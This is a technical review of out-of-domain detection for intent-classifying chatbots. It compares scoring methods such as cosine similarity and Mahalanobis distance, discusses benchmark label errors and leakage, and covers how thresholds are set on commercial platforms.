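Out-of-domain recall has improved much more, mainly with large language models. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) used CLINC150's out-of-domain queries to compare Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that was trained on the dataset. Claude received only the list of intents and could answer that none applied. In *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026), language models read samples of the same test queries, wrote their own list of categories, and then sorted every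 query into a category or marked it as out-of-scope.

| System | Known accuracy | Out-of-domain recall | Out-of-domain F1 | Use of out-of-domain queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with a threshold, Larson and colleagues | 96.2% | 52.3% | not given | 100, to choose the threshold |
| RoBERTa, Rodrigues and Vas | 96.0% | 58.1% | 73.0% | 250, as an extra class in training |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Rodrigues and Vas | 89.2% | 85.6% | 85.0% | none |
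| Language-model sorting, Löwe and Silcock | not comparable | 89.1% | 89.7% | samples of the test queries, without labels |

The last F1 is calculated from Löwe and Silcock's counts, in which the system correctly rejected 891 of the 1,000 out-of-domain queries and wrongly rejected 96 of the 4,500 known ones. This is the best result here, but the system wrote its categories after reading part of the test data, which an ordinary intent classifier cannot do.

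The other two results from 2026 are easier to compare. Their recall and F1 imply that RoBERTa wrongly rejected only about 11 known queries and Claude about 160. RoBERTa's rejections were nearly always right, but it made too few of them. It had no threshold, and adding one might have raised its recall but lowered its accuracy on known queries. Because the comparison covers only one setting of each system, it doesn't show how much closer RoBERTa could have come to Claude.

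The highest published scores on CLINC150 look even better with hidden intents. With 25%, 50% and 75% of the intents known, Rashwan and colleagues report out-of-domain F1 of 98.6%, 96.5% and 92.5%, and known F1 of 93% to 94%. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* reports out-of-domain F1 of 95.0%, 92.0% and 87.1%, but much lower known F1 of 71.8%, 80.0% and 66.3%.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the papers used different protocols. Rashwan and colleagues trained on artificial outliers and on questions from an unrelated reading-comprehension dataset. They also added CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-domain queries to every test set, including those for Banking77 and StackOverflow. Most of these queries are far from the known intents in those two datasets and presumably easy to reject. They write that they tuned the threshold on known inputs alone, but elsewhere describe a validation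 set that includes 221 out-of-domain questions. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* divides the data differently and uses some out-of-domain samples to set the width of its boundaries.

Despite these differences, the two papers report identical values for all 18 F1 scores of Zhang and colleagues' method, across three datasets and three proportions of known intents. Different test sets are very unlikely to produce the same scores to two decimal places, so at least one paper must contain scores copied from earlier work, not from a new run of the method. The margins over older methods are therefore weak evidence of progress.

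### Wrong labels and leaked test data

Some of the errors these tests count are caused by mistakes in the datasets. Löwe and Silcock found that CLINC150 labels "give me the weather forecast for today" as out-of-domain, although the dataset has a weather intent. A classifier that assigns the request to that intent is scored as making a false acceptance. The two also found five requests to change the name on a credit card account under the intent for changing a PIN, and three about a lost school report card under the intent for reporting a lost bank card. A detector that correctly rejected those eight requests would be scored as making eight false rejections.

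Banking77's labels seem to be worse. In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) used two automated methods and flagged more than 1,400 of the 10,003 training utterances (14%) as possibly mislabelled. Removing these utterances raised their classifier's F1 by 4.5%. Their count covers training data, but if the test labels are similarly unreliable, differences of a point or two between methods mean little. Hidden intents add to the problem because, if one overlaps with a known intent, a reasonable acceptance may be counted as a mistake.

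Leakage is harder to check because encoders and language models learn from huge amounts of public text, which may include the test queries. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that some public base models could reproduce complete test questions and answers from a group of 20 benchmarks. Giving those items no credit cut some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. Intent classification has at least one suspected case. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores for models with no training on the task, and suggests that examples from Speech-MASSIVE, a spoken intent dataset, may have been in their training data.

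An encoder can also gain an advantage without seeing any test queries. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for search models, points out that training on a dataset's official training portion teaches a model what that dataset's texts are like. This matters especially for hidden intents, because an encoder trained on all of Banking77's training queries has learned to group the queries of every intent, including those that a researcher later hides from the classifier built on top of it. None of these papers measures how much leakage raises out-of-domain scores on CLINC150 or Banking77, and Song and colleagues say that they haven't ruled out leakage in their own results.

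### Test traffic and live traffic

In *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) built test sets from the first messages that users sent to three live chatbots over 15 days. The chatbots served a mattress shop, a seller of fitness supplements and a gaming site. Experts had written the training examples, as they would for a new chatbot. Out-of-domain messages made up 42%, 54% and 72% of the three test sets, far more than the 18% in CLINC150. The proportion might be different for later messages in a conversation.

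The messages contained slang, misspellings and mixtures of languages. Even with a threshold of 0.1, which rejects very little, BERT's known accuracy was 73.5%, 83.6% and 58.5% on the three sets. Many out-of-domain messages also received high confidence scores. All four commercial and open-source platforms in the study classified "Covid19 how can you deliver" as a question about whether the shop delivers to a particular postcode. Human annotators agreed with each other on only 73% to 80% of the messages, mostly because the intents lacked clear boundaries, so some of the answers counted as errors are debatable.

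Newer methods do better on such data but still make many mistakes. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, labelled 6,492 messages from a dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. When a specially trained language model made the final decision on every message, out-of-domain recall was 69.8% and precision was 50.8%. About half of its rejections were therefore wrong, which recall alone would not have shown.

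Qian and colleagues found a similar drop when they moved from public datasets to real messages. Their method lowers the intent classifier's confidence based on the input's distance from the nearest training example. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known inputs, it accepted 27% of out-of-domain inputs on average across all their datasets. On the HINT3 data, with some intents also hidden, it accepted 71%.

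Businesses usually judge a live assistant by its containment rate, the share of conversations it doesn't hand to a human agent for quality reasons. Qian and colleagues say that known accuracy is the best pre-launch guide to containment, but that a good system also needs to detect out-of-domain inputs. Containment seems a poor measure of that ability, because passing an unsupported request to a person lowers the rate even when it is the right choice, and a customer who gives up after an irrelevant answer may count as contained.

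Before releasing their new detector, Qian and colleagues ran it for months on a random 10% of live traffic without showing users the results. For more than 85% of the queries, the top confidence changed by less than 10%. This was reassuring for customers, whose dialogue rules often depend on the confidence score, but it didn't measure whether the detector's rejections were correct. Live messages arrive without labels, so people would have to read and label a sample to check that, as Zaera and colleagues did.

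## Is cosine similarity a better score than the alternatives?

In tests that include both, cosine similarity usually performs nearly as well as Mahalanobis distance, the strongest alternative, and both do better than scores computed from a classifier's outputs. The encoder and the number of examples per intent often matter more than the choice between cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance.

### Four other scores

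Each score below is higher for more familiar inputs.

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any intent. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* made it the standard point of comparison. This score relies on the classifier spreading its probability over several intents for unfamiliar inputs, which didn't happen with the question about calories in an apple.

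The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps the overall level of the logits that softmax discards:

score = log [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

(The energy itself is the negative of this number.) For the apple question, with logits of −3.0, −4.5 and −6.0, the score is −2.76. For the balance question, whose logits are all 10 higher, it is 7.24. A threshold of 0 separates the two questions, even though softmax gives them the same percentages. The score relies on unfamiliar inputs getting lower logits overall. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the percentages nor the training loss.

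Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding lies from a centroid, relative to how much known inputs vary in that direction. Kimin Lee and colleagues used it to detect unfamiliar images in 2018, and Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied it to intents. With a minus sign to turn the squared distance into a score, the formula is

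score = −min over c of (x − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ(c))

where x is the input's embedding and μ(c) is the centroid of intent c. The covariance matrix Σ records how embeddings vary around their own centroids. The formula assumes that each intent's embeddings form a bell-shaped cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape and orientation.

The last score is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour among the known examples. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, write it as

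score = −‖z − z(k)‖

where z is the input's embedding scaled to length 1 and z(k) is the k-th closest example, also scaled. It assumes nothing about the shape of an intent, only that known inputs have enough known examples nearby.

Because distance and cosine give the same ranking for vectors of length 1, this score with k = 1 is equivalent to the nearest-example rule. With k = 5, the system accepts an input only when at least five stored examples are close enough, so a single mislabelled example can't get an input accepted by itself.

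Mahalanobis distance needs far more data than cosine similarity because it requires estimating a covariance matrix. For embeddings of 384 numbers, such as MiniLM's, that matrix has 73,920 separate entries. Cosine similarity is computed directly from the embeddings.

### How Mahalanobis distance and cosine can disagree

Suppose an intent's embeddings have two dimensions and form a cloud around (4, 0). The cloud is tall and thin, with a standard deviation of 0.2 horizontally and 2 vertically. Two new inputs arrive, at (4, 3) and (6, 0).

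| Input | Cosine with the centroid | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.80 | 3 | 1.5 |
| (6, 0) | 1.00 | 2 | 10 |

The input at (4, 3) is 1.5 standard deviations from the centre, in a direction where known inputs vary a lot. The input at (6, 0) is 10 standard deviations away, in a direction where they hardly vary. A minimum cosine of 0.9 accepts only the input at (6, 0), while a maximum Mahalanobis distance of 3 accepts only the one at (4, 3).

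Cosine similarity doesn't reflect the second input's odd position because it doesn't depend on length. But the two scores can also disagree when all embeddings have length 1. For example, a cloud of embeddings might have a standard deviation of 10 degrees in one direction and 2 degrees in the other. An input 20 degrees from the centre in the wide direction has a cosine of 0.94 and is 2 standard deviations out. An input 10 degrees from the centre in the narrow direction has a higher cosine, 0.98, but is 5 standard deviations out.

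These examples compare an input with a centroid. The nearest-example rule can fit a stretched cloud without a covariance matrix if the stored examples cover its full length.

Podolskiy and colleagues found that the directions in which known inputs vary least help to detect out-of-domain inputs. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the 150 known intents in CLINC150. Afterward, the intents' centroids were almost at right angles to each other, with known inputs close around them, so a small number of directions accounted for most of the variation. Out-of-domain inputs stood out in the remaining directions. Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences in those directions because it divides by the variance in each direction. RoBERTa did not show this pattern before fine-tuning.

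Podolskiy and colleagues didn't test cosine similarity, but they compared other scores on CLINC150. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 98.4%, against 97.1% for the maximum softmax probability. It also reduced FPR95, here a rate of false acceptance, from 12.5% to 7.3%. Euclidean distance did much worse. Even with Mahalanobis distance, the system had trouble with out-of-domain inputs that were close to a known intent. For example, one intent covered only sending text messages, but the system accepted "read my friend's text message".

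### Embeddings crowded into a narrow cone

Some encoders produce embeddings that point in similar directions whatever the text. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that word vectors from BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading out evenly. This property is called anisotropy, and it also affects sentence embeddings. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured the average cosine between random pairs of texts for 19 encoders. The average was 0.996 for GPT-2 and 0.954 for RoBERTa, but 0.018 for a version of MiniLM trained to compare sentences.

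A simple model shows how a cone narrows the range of scores. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and a perpendicular individual part of length 1. If the cosine between two individual parts is s, the cosine between the full embeddings is (9 + s)/10. Two unrelated texts, with s = 0, score 0.90, and two closely related texts, with s = 0.8, score 0.98. A threshold of 0.8 would accept both pairs, but a threshold of 0.95 would still separate them.

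In this model, compressing the scores into a narrower range makes thresholds harder to choose but doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same. The order gets worse when embeddings also vary greatly along a few directions that have little to do with meaning, because those directions then dominate the cosine.

Parupudi's results fit this distinction. He tested 19 similarity measures on seven datasets of sentence pairs and checked how well each measure's ranking of the pairs matched the labels. For the ten encoders whose variance was spread over many directions, the best alternative improved on cosine's rank correlation by only 0.001 on average. These ten included E5-large, even though its random pairs have an average cosine of 0.70. For the other nine, whose variance was concentrated in a few directions, the improvement was 0.055.

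To test the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance from each encoder's embeddings. On the nine crowded encoders, cosine's average correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives lost most of their advantage. Removing ten random directions had little effect. Mahalanobis distance might help in a similar way, since it reduces the weight of directions with high variance, but it wasn't among the 19 measures.

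This supports using cosine similarity to rank inputs when the encoder was trained to compare sentences. However, a threshold that works for one encoder may not work for another. A minimum of 0.7 is strict for MiniLM, but two random texts score about 0.7 with E5-large.

### Can cosine values be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a different objection in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They study recommendation models, which learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Different sets of vectors can fit the data equally well but give very different cosines for the same pair.

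If two items are at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user is at (2, 3), the user's dot products with the items are 5 and −1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying the items' second coordinates by 0.1 and the user's by 10 moves the items to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and the user to (2, 30). The dot products, and therefore the predictions, stay the same, but the cosine between the items becomes 0.98. Multiplying the items' second coordinates by 10 and dividing the user's by 10 instead makes the cosine −0.98.

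The regularisation used in training, a penalty that discourages large values, determines whether this freedom remains. Steck and colleagues prove that if the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of vectors, every such rescaling is an equally good solution. In one extreme case, a rescaling makes each item similar only to itself. If the penalty applies to each set separately, the cosines are unique, but they may still not be the best guide to meaning.

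The proof covers linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but don't prove it, and they suggest training on cosine similarity directly. Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the ambiguity disappears when a suitable training objective keeps embeddings at length 1. Bouhsine blames the mismatch between training and use rather than cosine itself. Dividing embeddings by their length after training on dot products doesn't fix the problem, because cosine similarity already does that.

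For intent detection, the objection is stronger for some encoders than for others. Tageldien and colleagues trained theirs to raise the similarity between requests with the same intent, so stretching one coordinate would change the similarities that this training optimises. In a BERT classifier with an ordinary softmax layer, however, multiplying one coordinate of the embeddings by 10 and dividing the matching weights in the last layer by 10 changes the cosines between embeddings but leaves every logit unchanged. The rest of the training process may favour one scaling, but not necessarily one that suits cosine.

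Mahalanobis distance avoids the problem because rescaling a coordinate also changes its variance, and the two changes cancel. This is a good theoretical reason to prefer it for embeddings from a softmax classifier, if there are enough examples to estimate the covariance matrix.

### What fine-tuning does to the scores

Fine-tuning an encoder on the known classes can make far out-of-domain inputs harder to detect and near ones easier. Uppaal and colleagues compared RoBERTa before and after ordinary classifier fine-tuning. For the far test, they used newsgroup posts as the known inputs and CLINC150 queries as the out-of-domain inputs. For the near test, they split news articles by topic and held some topics out of training.

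| Test | Score | AUROC before fine-tuning | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | k-th nearest neighbour | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| Far | Mahalanobis distance | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Near | k-th nearest neighbour | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| Near | Mahalanobis distance | 55.0% | 87.7% |

Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa placed all the newsgroup posts in one tight cluster, with the centroids of different topics only 1.5 degrees apart on average. This cluster was distinct from other kinds of text, but the topics within it were not distinct from one another. After one pass through the training data, the centroids were about 91 degrees apart. Out-of-domain inputs could then land in the gaps between classes, which made inputs far from the training domain harder to detect.

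Newsgroup posts are long and CLINC150 queries are short, so the perfect scores on the far test may be a poor guide to performance in a chatbot that receives short messages on every subject. The near test is closer to the problem of a bank whose customers ask for banking services it doesn't offer, and fine-tuning helped a great deal on that test. Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping training early when far inputs matter. With one training method, AUROC on a far test fell from 95.5% after one pass through the data to 91.9% after ten.

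The training objective matters too. Zhou and colleagues added a contrastive loss, which pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. Their preferred version pushes examples from different classes apart until they are farther from each other than any two examples of the same class in the current batch. They fine-tuned a large version of RoBERTa on four datasets of reviews, newsgroup posts and questions, and used texts from other tasks as far inputs. The table gives the average FPR95, where lower is better.

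| Training | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier training | 35.0% | 34.7% | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| With a standard contrastive loss | 46.3% | 43.5% | 10.5% | 13.0% |
| With their margin-based loss | 33.7% | 31.0% | 1.7% | 3.8% |

Mahalanobis distance was slightly better than cosine similarity in every row, and both were far better than the softmax and energy scores. The standard contrastive loss made all four scores worse, so pulling examples of the same class together doesn't always help.

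The gains were smaller on out-of-domain inputs that resembled the training data. When Zhou and colleagues hid one class from a dataset and treated it as out-of-domain, they tested only softmax and Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance led by less than two points after ordinary training, and no combination reached an AUROC of 80%.

### Large language models as encoders

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest case for cosine similarity. The paper tests LLaMA, Meta's family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Each text's embedding was the model's vector for its last token, and its score was its highest cosine similarity to any example in a validation set.

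Without fine-tuning, cosine similarity had an AUROC of 99.0% to 99.9% on far out-of-domain inputs for every size of LLaMA that Liu and colleagues tested. Mahalanobis distance did equally well. Softmax and energy did badly, partly because they computed both scores from the probability that the model would write the first token of each class name, and an untuned model often doesn't answer with a class name.

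For near inputs, they took CLINC150's banking intents and hid half of them. Larger models did better:

| Untuned model | Cosine, AUROC | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Softmax, AUROC | Cosine, FPR95 | Mahalanobis, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 89.1% | 89.6% | 72.0% | 58.7% | 56.8% |
| LLaMA 13B | 90.3% | 90.5% | 73.9% | 51.4% | 40.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 91.0% | 89.5% | 73.3% | 42.4% | 47.2% |
| LLaMA 65B | 95.6% | 95.1% | 82.3% | 20.0% | 25.5% |

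Despite an AUROC of 89.1%, the 7B model accepted 58.7% of unsupported requests at a threshold that accepted 95% of known ones. Even the 65B model accepted one in five unsupported requests, though only 7.6% on travel intents.

Liu and colleagues say that cosine outperforms the other scores, but their results for untuned models don't support a general advantage over Mahalanobis distance. Across four model sizes and four sets of known inputs, Mahalanobis had the higher AUROC in ten of the 16 cases, cosine in five, and the two tied in one. Most of the differences were under one percentage point.

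Cosine has a much clearer advantage when examples are scarce. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model to write the name of the correct intent, using one, five, ten or all of the available examples per intent. They limited the validation set, which the scores depend on, to the same number of examples per intent. The table shows AUROC on the banking intents.

| Examples per intent | Accuracy on known intents | Cosine | Mahalanobis | Softmax | Energy |
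|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.9% | 90.5% | 50.0% | 84.6% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 96.2% | 86.3% | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 94.9% | 96.8% | 93.7% | 90.2% | 91.9% |
| All | 97.3% | 96.4% | 95.8% | 93.6% | 93.0% |

With one example per intent, each centroid is identical to its only example. The estimated variance is therefore zero in every direction, and Mahalanobis distance detects out-of-domain inputs no better than chance. It improves with more examples and nearly matches cosine when all of them are available. On this evidence, cosine is the better choice for a new chatbot with five or ten examples per intent.

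Changing the encoder made a larger difference than changing the score. On the same banking test, with all the examples, a fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 79.3% with cosine and 82.1% with Mahalanobis, compared with 96.4% and 95.8% for LLaMA. RoBERTa often misclassified questions about bills, such as "what are my bills this month", as questions about a bank balance. LLaMA classified most of these correctly but failed on "what is the balance on my bills".

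Liu and colleagues attribute cosine's success to isotropy, meaning that embeddings are spread evenly in all directions. On CLINC150, the average cosine between two sentences was 0.47 with LLaMA 7B and 0.999 with RoBERTa. That difference may help explain LLaMA's advantage on near inputs, but isotropy can't fully explain cosine's success. In their far test with newsgroup posts as the known inputs, cosine reached 99.8% with untuned RoBERTa, the same as with LLaMA 7B, even though RoBERTa's embeddings point in nearly the same direction. LLaMA's average of 0.47 is also well above the value near zero that isotropic embeddings would give. Parupudi did not test LLaMA, but he classed two similar models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, as anisotropic. LLaMA is also about 20 times as large as the RoBERTa model in the comparison and learned from more text, either of which could explain its better embeddings.

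### Tests with newer embedding models

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, apply the same idea to the safety of language models, treating ordinary, safe prompts as known and flagging anything unusual as potentially harmful. Mahalanobis distance from the centre of 10,000 safe texts separated safe from toxic texts with an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 73.3% for Euclidean distance. This agrees with what Podolskiy and colleagues found for intents, but the comparison used distance from a single centre, so it did not test the nearest-example rule.

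The full system uses three recent embedding models, including Qwen3-Embedding, and uses neighbours instead of a single centre. It draws a ball around each safe example that just reaches the example's k-th nearest neighbour, then checks whether a new prompt falls inside any ball, and how many. The balls are small where safe examples are dense and large where they are sparse, so the system doesn't rely on one fixed distance. Two of its four measurements also use the prompt's neighbours among other new prompts, which would be awkward for a chatbot that has to judge one message at a time.

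On a benchmark of offensive posts, the best version caught 95% of them while wrongly flagging 2.0% of safe prompts. However, the safe prompts came from collections of instructions for AI assistants and the offensive posts did not, so the system could have succeeded partly by recognising a different kind of text. When Ganguly and colleagues took safe and harmful responses from the same dataset, where the pairs often had cosines above 0.95, every method they tried performed close to chance. They attribute this to the dataset, whose supposedly safe responses contain a lot of profanity. The system did much better on harmful requests disguised as study questions, with an AUROC of 98%.

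Neither Ganguly and colleagues nor Parupudi tested intents. Liu and colleagues compared cosine and Mahalanobis distance on the banking intents with two more fine-tuned language models. Cosine's AUROC was 1.1 points higher with OPT 6.7B and 0.3 points higher with LLaMA 2 7B. Those models date from 2022 and 2023, so a developer with a newer encoder should compare the two scores on their own data.

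## How is a threshold set by hand, and what does the control buy?

A hand-set threshold is a number that a developer chooses, not one that the classifier learns in training. Some developers keep their software's default, while others calculate a value from labelled inputs.

### Four rules for choosing the number

The usual rules give different thresholds even on the ten inputs to the banking assistant. The six known inputs scored 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.78 and 0.70, and the four out-of-domain inputs scored 0.81, 0.74, 0.55 and 0.31.

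The simplest rule is a fixed default, such as 0.5, which requires no data. Another is to score a validation set of known inputs and take the highest threshold that accepts at least 95% of them. A developer who also has out-of-domain examples can take the threshold with the highest sum of known accuracy and out-of-domain recall, or the one with the highest value of Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests:

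J = share of known inputs accepted − share of out-of-domain inputs accepted

J is 1 when a threshold separates the two groups perfectly and 0 when it accepts the same share of both.

| Rule | Threshold | False rejections (of 6) | False acceptances (of 4) | Needs out-of-domain examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | 0.50 | 0 | 3 | No |
| Accept 95% of known inputs | 0.70 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Known accuracy plus out-of-domain recall | 0.83 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
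| Youden's J | 0.83 | 2 | 0 | Yes |

(For the last two rules, any value above 0.81 and up to 0.85 does equally well, and 0.83 is the midpoint.)

The last two rules give the same result here, but they count misclassified inputs differently. Raising the threshold from 0.78 to 0.80 rejects "Move my whole balance to savings", which the classifier had assigned to the wrong intent. J falls because the system now rejects another known input, while known accuracy stays the same because the system was already getting that input wrong. The accuracy rule seems preferable when a wrong action is worse than a request to rephrase.

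Both rules depend heavily on which out-of-domain examples the developer has collected. Suppose the developer had collected only the questions about exchange rates and apples, which scored 0.55 and 0.31. Any threshold above 0.55 and up to 0.70 would then give a perfect J, but it would accept the requests to raise a card limit and to cancel a recurring payment. The collection therefore needs near out-of-domain examples as well as far ones.

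### What each error costs

None of these rules accounts for how much harm an error does. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are out-of-domain. The developer can choose a strict threshold, with a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 15%, or a loose one, with rates of 30% and 3%.

| Threshold | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 135 |
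| Loose | 30 | 27 |

Compared with the loose threshold, the strict threshold prevents 20 false acceptances but adds 108 false rejections. It does less harm overall only if a false acceptance is more than 108/20, or 5.4, times as harmful as a false rejection. The loose threshold is probably better if a false acceptance just gives the customer an irrelevant answer, but the strict one is probably better if it can start a transfer.

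The break-even point also depends on the traffic:

break-even = (known share / out-of-domain share) × (added false rejection rate / prevented false acceptance rate)

The break-even ratio is (0.9/0.1) × (0.12/0.20) = 5.4 when 10% of traffic is out-of-domain, and 1.4 when 30% is. In the three HINT3 test sets, 42% to 72% of users' first messages were out-of-domain. The same error rates would give a ratio between 0.8 and 0.2 there, so the strict threshold could be better even if a false rejection were worse than a false acceptance.

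Even a rule that doesn't specify how harmful each error is makes an assumption about it. Maximising J favours the strict threshold, which scores 0.75 against 0.67 for the loose one, whatever share of inputs is out-of-domain. Because J gives the two error rates equal weight, using it assumes that a false acceptance is nine times as harmful as a false rejection when 10% of inputs are out-of-domain, and 2.3 times as harmful when 30% are. Minimising total errors assumes that both errors are equally harmful. With 10% out-of-domain traffic, this favours the loose threshold, which makes 57 errors, compared with 145 for the strict one.

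A developer can also set two thresholds and have the assistant ask the user to confirm an intent that scores between them before acting on it. Cognigy, a platform for customer-service assistants, does this with a confidence threshold that defaults to 0.4 and a lower "reconfirmation" threshold that defaults to 0.2.

In the example with 100 out-of-domain inputs, 20 of them and 108 known inputs score between the strict and loose thresholds. If users always answered the confirmation question correctly, the assistant would make 10 false acceptances and 27 false rejections but ask 128 extra questions. This is better than the strict threshold alone if a question does less than 84% as much harm as a false rejection. It is better than the loose threshold alone if 128 questions do less harm than 20 false acceptances. For an assistant that can move money, one extra question seems a minor inconvenience.

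### A demonstration with four routes

Aurelio's *Threshold Optimization*, a guide to the older version of its Semantic Router library, gives a worked example of tuning. The router has four routes (politics, chitchat, mathematics and biology), each with five or six example texts and a starting similarity threshold of 0.5. It scores 100% on four test questions, but 34.85% (23 correct) on a larger set of 66.

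The guide then runs a function called `fit`, which tries random combinations of thresholds and keeps the most accurate one. After 500 tries, the thresholds are 0.05 for politics, 0.18 for mathematics, 0.21 for biology and 0.32 for chitchat. The search takes about a second and raises accuracy to 89.39%, or 59 correct answers.

The gain doesn't show how well the router would handle new questions, because the guide fits and scores the thresholds on the same 66 examples. One of them, "Nice weather we're having.", matches a stored chitchat example except for the capital letter and full stop.

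The 89.39% accuracy also doesn't show that the router rejects anything. Only seven of the 66 questions belong to none of the routes, so a router that accepted all seven and sent the other 59 to the correct routes would get the same score. Aurelio included the out-of-domain questions so that the thresholds wouldn't "collapse to zero", but with so few of them, rejecting any adds little to overall accuracy.

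The demonstration shows how unsuitable a default threshold can be for a particular encoder. Aurelio warns developers not to read much into the fitted values. It also notes that suitable thresholds for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 tend to be between 0.5 and 0.8.

API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* reports a September 2026 test of five encoders on the same 250 English and Chinese texts. API7 compared the texts, which included harmful and ordinary requests, with lists of forbidden examples. In English, the highest similarity score for an unrelated, ordinary request was 0.198 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 0.542 with Google's gemini-embedding-001. A threshold of 0.55 blocked no ordinary requests with OpenAI's encoder and 55% of them with Google's.

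### From a score to a probability

In version 1.0 of Aurelio's library, `fit` uses labelled queries to learn a curve that converts a similarity score into the probability that the top route is correct, instead of searching for thresholds as it did before. The developer then sets a minimum probability. A threshold of 0.9 is supposed to mean that at least 90% of accepted queries get the right route. A probability is easier to relate to the consequences of errors than a raw similarity score is.

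The labelled queries have to be separate from the examples stored in the router. A stored example matches itself with a similarity near 1, so fitting on stored examples would, according to Aurelio AI, make the router accept only near-perfect matches. The library gives a warning if the labelled queries include any stored examples.

The probability also depends on the share of labelled queries that are out-of-domain. Suppose that share is 10%, and that at a certain score 90% of the labelled queries have the right route and the other 10% are out-of-domain. The router then reports 90% confidence at that score. If out-of-domain queries later make up 30% of the traffic and nothing else changes, the route will be right only 70% of the time at that score, but the router will still report 90%.

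### What current platforms let developers set

The threshold on a platform's settings page may apply to a similarity score or a classifier's confidence score, and the two are not interchangeable. AISIX, API7's model gateway, uses the highest cosine similarity between the input and a route's examples. Google's Dialogflow CX, Amazon Lex V2 and Rasa use a confidence score from a trained classifier.

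| Platform | What the threshold applies to | Default or sample value | Where a developer can set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISIX | Cosine similarity | 0.75 in a sample, with 0.8 for one route | Router or route |
| Semantic Router 1.0 | Similarity before calibration, probability after it | No default | Router, route or single query |
| Dialogflow CX | Classifier confidence | Default of 0.3 | Each flow and language |
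| Amazon Lex V2 | Classifier confidence | Developer must supply a value | Each language and region |
| Rasa | Classifier confidence | 0.6 in a textbook example | Fallback component |

AISIX can suggest a starting threshold for each route by comparing similarities among that route's examples with similarities between routes. This needs no live traffic or out-of-domain examples. It may work badly when the routes cover very different subjects. Fei and Liu had this problem when distant topics left their accepted regions too large. An earlier version of API7's guide put typical scores for related texts at 0.4 to 0.65, below the 0.75 in its own sample configuration, so a developer who copied the sample could reject many reasonable requests.

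In Dialogflow CX, an input whose best confidence is below the threshold triggers a "no-match" event. Google Cloud's *Agent settings* says each language can have its own threshold because the best value varies by language. Developers can't switch rejection off by entering zero, because the system treats zero as the default of 0.3, according to *NluSettings*. Google Cloud now calls its older conversational agents "legacy" and presents CX Agent Studio, which builds assistants on generative AI, as the next step after Dialogflow CX. The fallback settings in *Project and agent settings* address a different problem, the model's failure to generate a response.

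Amazon Lex returns a ranked list of possible intents, with a fallback at the top if the best intent scores below the threshold. In an example from AWS's *CreateBotLocale* documentation, the threshold is 0.80 and the best intent scores 0.70, so Lex lists the fallback first, followed by the other intents.

Lex can also use the threshold to decide when to call a large language model. AWS's *Improve intent classification and slot resolution in Lex V2 with assisted NLU* describes a "Fallback" mode in which the language model takes over when the classifier's confidence is too low. Raising the threshold then sends more inputs to the language model instead of rejecting them. In "Primary" mode, the language model handles every input first.

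Rasa's fallback component has a second setting that rejects an input when the confidence scores of the top two intents are too close. An example from Packt, a publisher of programming books, sets the main threshold to 0.6 and the minimum gap between the top two scores to 0.1. The second setting detects uncertainty between two known intents, but an out-of-domain input can still pass both checks if it gets a high score for just one intent.

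A confidence of 0.7 doesn't mean that the classifier is right 70% of the time. Rasa's *Confidence and Fallback Intents*, written for an old version, warns that confidence is "not a true probability" and that one of Rasa's standard configurations usually produces very low values while another produces very high ones. AWS's *nluIntentConfidence*, from the documentation for an older version of Lex, calls the score relative and says it may change as Amazon improves the service. A fixed threshold can therefore become stricter or looser over time.

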